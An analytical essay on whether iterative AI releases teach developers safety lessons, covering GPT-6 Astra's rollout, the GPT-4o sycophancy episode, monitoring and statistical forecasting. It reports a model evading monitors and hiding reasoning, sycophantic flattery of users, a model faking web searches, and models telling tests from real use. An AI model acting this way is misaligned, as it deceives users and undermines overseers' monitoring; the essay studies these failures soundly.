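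The sources gave competition with Meta, Google and xAI as the reason for the hurry. OpenAI had worried about this effect before it released GPT-4. The GPT-4 System Card listed "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would each slow it. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also noted that, judging by recent launches, a quiet announcement does little to help when the product offers something new that anyone can use, probably referring to ChatGPT.

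### Seven weeks at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. New leaders also improved on the previous leader by less than GPT-4 had.

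Iterative deployment is meant to proceed in small steps. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes, though he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Frequent releases suit some kinds of learning better than others. A company can discover a new trick for getting around its filters within days. Finding out whether pupils learn less when they rely on a chatbot takes at least a school year. By then several newer models will have led the index, so researchers who found an effect could hardly tell which model had caused it.

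Epoch's figure covers the whole industry, so someone who uses only one company's products sees fewer changes. But OpenAI alone released at least seven GPT-6 models between 3 September and 17 November 2026, according to the dated list on OpenAI's *Research* page and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Within ten days that November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models.

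GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, roughly the interval between the releases of the last two sizes of GPT-2. The time to study each release before the next has therefore not always shrunk since 2019, but there is far more to study because people now use these models for paid work and connect them to their own files and software.

### Would rivals have released anyway?

Developers who release early can argue that holding back achieves nothing, because someone else will release a similar model. The history of GPT-2 partly supports this argument. By August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. By November, other developers had released larger models.

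Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If a company withheld a model for a year, people might well be able to download an equally capable one long before the year ended. But the gap might be wider if the leading companies released less, since their competitors study and imitate what they publish.

Other developers also limited their releases in 2019. The AI company Hugging Face and a research team in Seattle adopted staged release, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. As of August, nobody had published a language model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

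Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 is harder to reconcile with the claim that rivals would have gone ahead regardless. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the publicly available models had narrowed. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Neither company had announced a planned launch date beforehand, but ChatGPT very probably led both to launch sooner.

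The argument is strong when several companies are about to release similar models, but weak for the company that goes first. Somebody would surely have launched a popular chatbot eventually, but a delay of some months could still have been worthwhile, as OpenAI's forecasters thought it was with GPT-4.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

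A developer can learn a lot from tests before the public is involved. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

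OpenAI also found a change for the worse. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model without fixing this problem, but disclosed it publicly.

Astra improved on Sol much more in some abilities than in others. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored 72.6 percent at operating a computer, against 65.7 for Sol. On a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 5.5 to 100 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again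 did much better than Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws. An index that averages many abilities can therefore rise smoothly even when one dangerous ability improves sharply.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 3 September it gave access to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and promised the model to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers to Pro, the most expensive personal plan, complained about the wait. The next day OpenAI began to let in Pro and Business customers, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Altman apologised for the rollout, and by 7 September it had extended to the Plus and Enterprise plans.

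A first stage of one day is too short to teach anybody much. OpenAI had also announced the next stage before the first organisations could report anything, so it can hardly have based that decision on their experience. That same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. OpenAI could have kept Astra within Daybreak for a few weeks and compared real use with its laboratory results. Because it didn't, condition 1 was only partly met despite all the testing.

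After the first days, access depended mainly on price. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* reports that OpenAI excluded free users and those on the cheaper Go plan. It also reports that OpenAI estimated a Plus subscriber could send five to 45 messages in five hours, compared with 100 to 900 on the $200 plan. These limits reduce total use, but they don't select the people with whom a trial would be safest.

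OpenAI was much more deliberate about who could do what with Astra. It let the public use the model for defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but blocked the model from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, before other defenders. Whenever Astra used tools, OpenAI also monitored it with software that could stop a task.

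Even so, OpenAI quickly expanded Astra's permitted uses in another way. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Users have fewer chances to notice a mistake when an agent works continuously than when it finishes a task and stops.

The wider public received related models soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper models, trained with methods similar to Astra's, on 22 September. On 7 October the company began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide. If Astra's training methods have a weakness that takes months to show, the cheaper models may well share it.

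OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education customers and to programmers, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The new model scored only 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one broad test of professional tasks. But OpenAI reported important progress in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it added further filters for cybersecurity requests.

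## Do developers learn from each release?

The time between two releases makes the second one safer only if the developer learns something during it. A company that reads a complaint learns something, but much less than one that finds and fixes the underlying fault. A complete lesson has five steps: somebody observes a problem, traces it to a cause, acts on it and checks that the fix worked, and the company publishes the result.

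A busy company is most likely to skip the check and the publication, because by then the complaints have usually stopped. Without the check, it may keep a safeguard that does nothing. If it doesn't publish, nobody else learns from the release, although OpenAI argues for gradual release partly on the grounds that society will learn too. Van de Poel's condition 2 requires someone to monitor data and risks with due care for privacy. This mainly concerns the first step, on which the others depend.

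### What people did with GPT-3

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. It had designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. Many abusers used the model for other purposes, such as writing spam for dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Medical spam was easy to imagine, but OpenAI had misjudged which abuses would be common and learned this only from how people used the model.

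OpenAI then redirected its detection work towards the abuses it was seeing. It found that academic tests often didn't reflect them, so it wrote its own tests and filters for hate speech, violence, erotic content and self-harm. At least one lesson carried over to later models, because OpenAI also used the filters to clean their training data. It had been lax about this with GPT-3, which it had regarded as a research project and not a product.

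OpenAI reported that limiting the length of GPT-3's outputs had little effect on violations, a rare case of a company checking a safeguard and disclosing that it had failed. But it did not report whether its new filters reduced medical spam or anything else. It admitted that its internal studies of the models' effects on society often left it with more questions than answers. Its only figure for misuse was "hundreds of actors". Readers can't tell from this whether misuse was rare or detection was poor without knowing how many people used the model or how many abusers went unnoticed. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

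### An update that flattered people

OpenAI has documented one lesson in much more detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

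A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how it happened. OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes that it tests separately. It trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

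The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The staff who try out each model by hand were less sure. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. The company therefore had only the staff's vague unease to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

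OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. There is some evidence that people rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants thought a chatbot less useful and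 less enjoyable when it had instructions to be extra sycophantic. One possible reason for the difference is that some participants in the earlier study discussed a real conflict from their own lives, while Conlon and Schwardmann mostly set economic tasks such as choosing investments. They also suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like.

OpenAI concluded that real use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss. That is a fair description of what happened, but OpenAI did not necessarily need a full release to find the problem. Its own testers had noticed something beforehand, and other researchers had published tests for sycophancy as early as 2023, as Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) recount in *FIGS*. Under condition 1, OpenAI should have used such a test before the release. It probably could not have learned in a laboratory how many people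 had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a priority.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

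OpenAI called its explanation for GPT-4o's flattery an early assessment, and later research suggests that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was at most part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows several families of open models through their stages of training. Even the base models, which have had no training on user ratings, often gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Emotional validation rose sharply when developers trained the models on example answers, which normally happens before any reinforcement learning. The ratings may well explain why GPT-4o got worse that April, but a model trained without them would still have some tendency to flatter.

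### Did later models flatter less?

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5. A language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and talked to ChatGPT for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, because the version that programmers reach through the API can behave quite differently. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, weighted by severity. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o months before, so ChatGPT-5 was also better than the ordinary GPT-4o.

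But ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The study was small, with 56 conversations, and its human graders agreed only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the improvement followed a public backlash and several lawsuits, so OpenAI may have been responding to pressure as much as to lessons from its own monitoring.

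They also found that outsiders have great difficulty checking a fix. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. Two months later, the ratio had reversed under the same model name. A researcher's published result might therefore not describe the version customers were using by the time it appeared.

The evidence from the rest of the industry is less encouraging. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from the second half of 2026 in 390 conversations in which a simulated user put pressure on the model. Depending on the model, it gave in to or flattered the user in 26 to 64 percent of conversations. GPT-6 Astra had one of the lower rates, at 27.4 percent. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. They did not test GPT-4o, so the study does not provide a before-and-after comparison.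 They add that no change in training has yet reliably fixed the problem.

Telling Astra to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy rate to 3.1 percent, but in a separate set of conversations it ignored or misread what people said about their feelings in 15.5 percent of cases, up from 0.9 percent. A more careful prompt that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2 percent without making the model colder. A company that tested only for sycophancy would have preferred the accuracy prompt and missed that it made Astra worse at responding to people's feelings.

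Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in generation 2.5 and 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no steady rise in sycophancy over time.

The answer also depends on which test is used. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test that mainly measures agreement with a user's factual claims, and the least sycophantic on the other, which covers behaviors such as validation and indirect answers. A developer can therefore truthfully report progress on one test while users see no improvement.

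### What the monitoring picks up

OpenAI noticed the April fault within three days of starting the rollout, so it was clearly monitoring the release. Condition 2 also requires developers to monitor for the right things, and user ratings are a poor way to do that. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They found feedback tools that were hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return. When a user does press thumbs-down, the company still doesn't learn what was wrong with the answer.

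Ratings also come only from users, so they can miss harm to other people. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he may give it a thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate the response. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one designed not to be sycophantic.

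Some harm also develops too slowly to show up over a weekend. Kirgis and colleagues describe the many news reports that began to appear in the summer of 2025 about people whose long conversations with chatbots had fed delusions, sometimes ending in hospitalization or suicide. The public learned of these cases more from journalists and grieving families than from any published monitoring.

To find such cases earlier, a company would have to search long and very private conversations. Condition 2 requires both thorough monitoring and due care with privacy, which are hard to combine when people confide in the product. A company can reduce the conflict by having software search for warning signs and showing staff only a few conversations, but someone still has to decide what counts as a warning sign.

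Overall, developers do reasonably well on condition 2 for faults that appear quickly and annoy users. They do much worse for faults that users enjoy, that hurt someone else or that take months to develop. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to collect and analyse data on a system throughout its lifetime, which would help with slow harms. But as Frik and colleagues note, the duty applies to high-risk systems, a category that depends mostly on a system's purpose and doesn't automatically include general chatbots.

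### A reward that nobody chose

A released model can also change its successors without the five steps. People post the answers they like, and developers train the next model on text from the web, so it learns from what users selected. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop, which it calls "iterative deployment". The paper points out that GPT-3.5 learned from web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3.

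The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), directing robots on Mars (Rovers) and pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban). A program that checks solutions stood in for the users and discarded every wrong answer. The researchers kept the shortest correct answer to each puzzle. They trained the next generation of the model on these answers, including those from earlier generations, and repeated the process until they had five generations.

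The fifth generation solved 154 Blocksworld puzzles, 196 percent more than the original model's 52. It also solved 401 percent more Rovers puzzles and 196 percent more Sokoban puzzles. Most of the Blocksworld gain came from selecting which answers the model learned from. Without selection, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld puzzles, even though it had 4,017 answers to learn from instead of 356.

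The researchers tested the model on the puzzles it had trained on, so some of the gain may come from repeating known answers. But the model learned only from its own correct answers, so it had to solve each puzzle unaided once before it could repeat the solution. Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, and the fifth generation often found plans of up to 35.

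Corrêa and colleagues also proved that the loop is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a standard method, a developer adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ after $N$ answers in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to task $x_i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in $\theta$ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and $R_i$ is the reward for the answer. If the reward is 1 for every answer people keep and 0 for every answer they discard, the discarded answers drop out of the sum. The remaining sum points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers and differs only in size, by a factor equal to the share of answers kept. So training on the answers users keep is the same as rewarding the model for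 pleasing them.

In normal reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward and can make safety part of it. Here the reward is whatever made people keep an answer, and nobody has written that down. Corrêa and colleagues worry that this reward could work against a model's safety training, and that the biases of the people choosing the answers could build up over generations of models.

The thumbs signal in GPT-4o was similar to this hidden reward, but OpenAI's engineers had added it explicitly and could remove it. If people prefer to post answers that flatter them, that preference may enter the next model's training data, and developers would have no comparably simple signal to remove. How often this happens is unknown. The experiment used puzzles with right answers, which questions of taste don't have, and real developers filter their web data and mix it with much other data. The experiment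 therefore shows that the loop can be powerful when selection is strict, but not how powerful it is in commercial models.

### Compared with a designed experiment

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, examines what developers and institutions can learn by testing language models in everyday settings. In a footnote he sets aside the idea that introducing a technology is itself a social experiment, so he is not applying van de Poel's framework to AI releases, but several of his points still apply to them. Testing in everyday settings often has no control group and doesn't set out to test a hypothesis, because the people running it mainly want to make the technology work where it is being used.

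Conlon and Schwardmann registered their study plan in advance. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a series of decisions and randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, an extra sycophantic one or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Yet people who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations less extreme than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the opposite.

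A company that read only the conversations would have seen plenty of flattery and might well have concluded that it was driving people to extremes. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no chatbot prevented that mistake. The result covers short conversations about fairly sober decisions and is little evidence about somebody who talks to a chatbot every night for months. But it is a warning that experience from a release can lead a developer to overestimate harm as well as underestimate it.

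OpenAI's A/B tests have a comparison group, but they compare one version of ChatGPT with another, not with having no chatbot. The comparison ends once everyone has the new version. OpenAI said in 2019 what would make it reconsider releasing the full GPT-2, but in its accounts of the April 2025 update, it mentions no result that it had agreed in advance would stop the launch.

### Who keeps the results

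Mollen's main worry about this learning is that it has become private. As AI research moves from universities to companies, the companies decide which questions to study and may have commercial reasons to withhold the answers. Other researchers then can't repeat the work. Even when a public body pays for its own trial of a company's model, the company can benefit from the findings.

He also doubts that discovering a harm will necessarily lead to a change in the model. A toaster maker can redesign a dangerous part, but a language model has no single part that produces a particular bad answer. A school or ministry that only pays for access can't alter the model. He thinks monitoring might, at best, lead to a recall.

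The GPT-4o episode partly supports his view, since OpenAI's main remedy was to recall the update. But he is too pessimistic about the long run. After GPT-3, OpenAI used what it had learned to clean the training data of later models, and ChatGPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o. As defenders of iterative deployment claim, a developer that can't repair the current model can still build the next one differently.

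Developers also publish some of what they learn. OpenAI described the misuse of GPT-3, admitted that it had overruled its testers on GPT-4o, and disclosed in 2026 that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Kirgis and colleagues mention usage studies by both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's study, from September 2025, found that 70 percent of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work, which is useful for anyone deciding what to test. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent researchers have to take these reports on trust.

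Outside researchers also can't check OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter people. The account is unusually frank, but it omits the results of the A/B test and the weight OpenAI gave to each reward signal. Researchers would need OpenAI's model and data to train the update again without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and see whether it still flattered people.

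## Do lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones?

The safety case for iterative deployment depends on evidence about one model also applying to its more capable successor. This is plausible if progress is continuous, as OpenAI believes, but not guaranteed. Even when capabilities improve smoothly, two models with similar capabilities can behave differently in the situation that matters most.

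*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that a system is safe, considers a testing tool that engineers had validated only on the previous version of a system. It proposes checking whether the old evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. Suppose the claim is that a new model won't break into other people's computers. If the old model lacked the skill to do so, it would have had a clean record whether or not the new one was safe, so even a long clean record is no evidence for the claim.

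Lessons about people carry over to stronger models more easily than lessons about the models themselves. Fraudsters and spammers want much the same things from a new model as from the old one, so the patterns of misuse that OpenAI found with GPT-3 remained worth watching for. Filters and tests developed for one model can also remain useful for later ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) that testers had found in earlier periods. It also built tests from failures staff had encountered while using a long-running model internally, and OpenAI reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A company's staff can also get better at their jobs, for instance at noticing a bad update and withdrawing it over a weekend.

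Lessons from weaker models are least likely to hold for behaviour that requires a new ability. In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over whether large models gain abilities suddenly or whether all-or-nothing scoring only made it look that way. That debate has mostly ended, and neither answer would settle whether the lessons hold, because even an ability that improves smoothly for years can make a new kind of failure possible as soon as it becomes good enough.

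### A million clean uses

Even without a change of model, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose people use a model $n$ times without a serious failure, each use is independent of the others, and each has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing. The chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5 percent:

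$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

After a million uses without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3,000 serious failures. To lower the upper bound to one in a billion, a developer would need three billion uses without a serious failure.

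Makers of self-driving cars can hardly collect that much evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that confirming a very low failure rate may take an infeasible amount of failure-free driving. But people send the most popular chatbots billions of queries a day, so for common uses the amount of data is not the main difficulty.

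The rule's assumptions are a bigger problem. It assumes that uses are independent, which they aren't when people share a successful jailbreak online. It also assumes that the developer notices every serious failure, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how easily users can reward a failure instead of reporting it. Most importantly, it assumes that $p$ stays the same, which nobody can take for granted when the model changes.

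The bound also leaves out how bad each failure is. Expected harm is the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. If a new model is used as much as the old one and fails a tenth as often, but each failure does a thousand times as much damage, expected harm rises a hundredfold, even though the developer could truthfully report its lowest failure rate so far.

### Rockets and radiation machines

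Engineers sometimes justify reusing a component by calling it "proven in use", meaning that its service record shows it is safe. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives two examples of how such arguments can go wrong.

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Because the software had worked well on Ariane 4, engineers tested it less than they otherwise would have. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, which produced a number the software couldn't handle, and the guidance computers crashed on the rocket's first flight in June 1996. The fault was already in the software when Ariane 4 used it, but the weaker rocket couldn't trigger it.

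The other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed some practice to type that fast, so a change in the users was enough to expose the fault.

Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions imply about 50,000 treatments before the first accident in June 1985. By the rule of three, a hospital administrator could have expected at most about three accidents in the next 50,000. There were six by January 1987, and the makers had probably also changed the software during that time.

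Schäbe and Braband conclude that an argument from past use requires similar components in similar surroundings, and complete records of both use and failures. Even a bug fix usually makes a component count as a different one. By this standard, almost nothing learned from one frontier model would carry over to the next. That seems too strict, since people who have watched five versions of a chatbot know something about the sixth.

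Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something between counting the old record in full and throwing it away. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter without failure, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in summer. If $X_A$ is the failure rate in winter and $X_B$ the rate in summer, the assessor states how confident she is that summer is no worse:

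$$\Pr(X_B \leq X_A) = \phi$$

In the example, $\phi$ is 0.9 because summer has fewer dangerous driving situations. She is also 80 percent confident from the start that each season's failure rate is at most one in 10,000. These beliefs fit many probability distributions, so the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. Given 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4 percent confident that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises her confidence to 89.9 percent, but more winter scenarios after that add little. How high her confidence can go depends on her initial beliefs, including how sure she was that summer is no worse than winter.

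The ratio of 1,000 to 120 doesn't apply to AI, because the calculation changes only the season, not the car. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later work. But the structure of the argument does apply. A developer who counts an old model's record in favour of a new one needs a reason to think the new one is no worse. That reason has to come from tests of the new model or a good understanding of what changed, not from the old record.

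### From a small test to a large release

Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 queries and sees no failure. The rule of three treats all 1,000 results alike, although some queries may have come close to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, worked out how to use these near misses.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a jailbreak that fails at first may still work once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. When many people use a model, most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high those probabilities will get.

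It converts each probability into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and calls $Q_\psi(n)$ the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that for large $n$ this score often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$Q_\psi(n) \approx \alpha \log n + \beta$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. They can estimate the worst query in 100,000 from the worst 1 percent and the worst 0.1 percent of 1,000 queries.

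The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. The method also predicted fairly well when a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

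A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a warning that rough before release is still much better than none. A developer could also keep updating the forecast during a release and use it to decide how many more people to admit. This would give a staged release the kind of evidence that Astra's first day of limited access lacked.

But Jones and colleagues forecast from few uses of a model to many uses of the same model, so their forecasts don't show whether lessons from one model hold for the next. Even for a single model, their work only partly addresses the problem of scale. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the ones in the test, whereas attackers adapt and people find new uses. The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, and a popular chatbot receives far more than that.

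### Predicting the next model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Other software then searches the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using tools. The rate of misbehaviour in these answers is the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the actual rate after release.

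OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, the simulation got 92 percent right, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

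The simulation did less well against the crude forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. The crude forecast did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which is some of the best evidence that lessons transfer. But forecasts are most useful when something changes, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

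The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. What people asked evidently didn't change much from one model to the next.

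Old conversations can stay useful for a surprisingly long time. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but most categories stayed within a factor of three. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who can run such a test without OpenAI's private data.

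All this evidence comes from OpenAI, and some of it from looking back at models the company had already released. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated their method after the model came out. They also left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly concern ordinary chat.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and call other software hundreds of times in one task. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate those systems' responses. When this model had access to the original code and past responses, another model trying to tell the real record from the simulated one did no better than chance.

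A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent just one message a week, a failure at that rate would happen 6,000 times a week. Old conversations also give a new model little opportunity to use abilities its predecessor lacked. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when models' abilities change suddenly.

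### When the model recognises the test

Developers also test for dangers that never come up in ordinary conversations. These tests are predictive only if a model behaves the same way in them as in real use, which becomes doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

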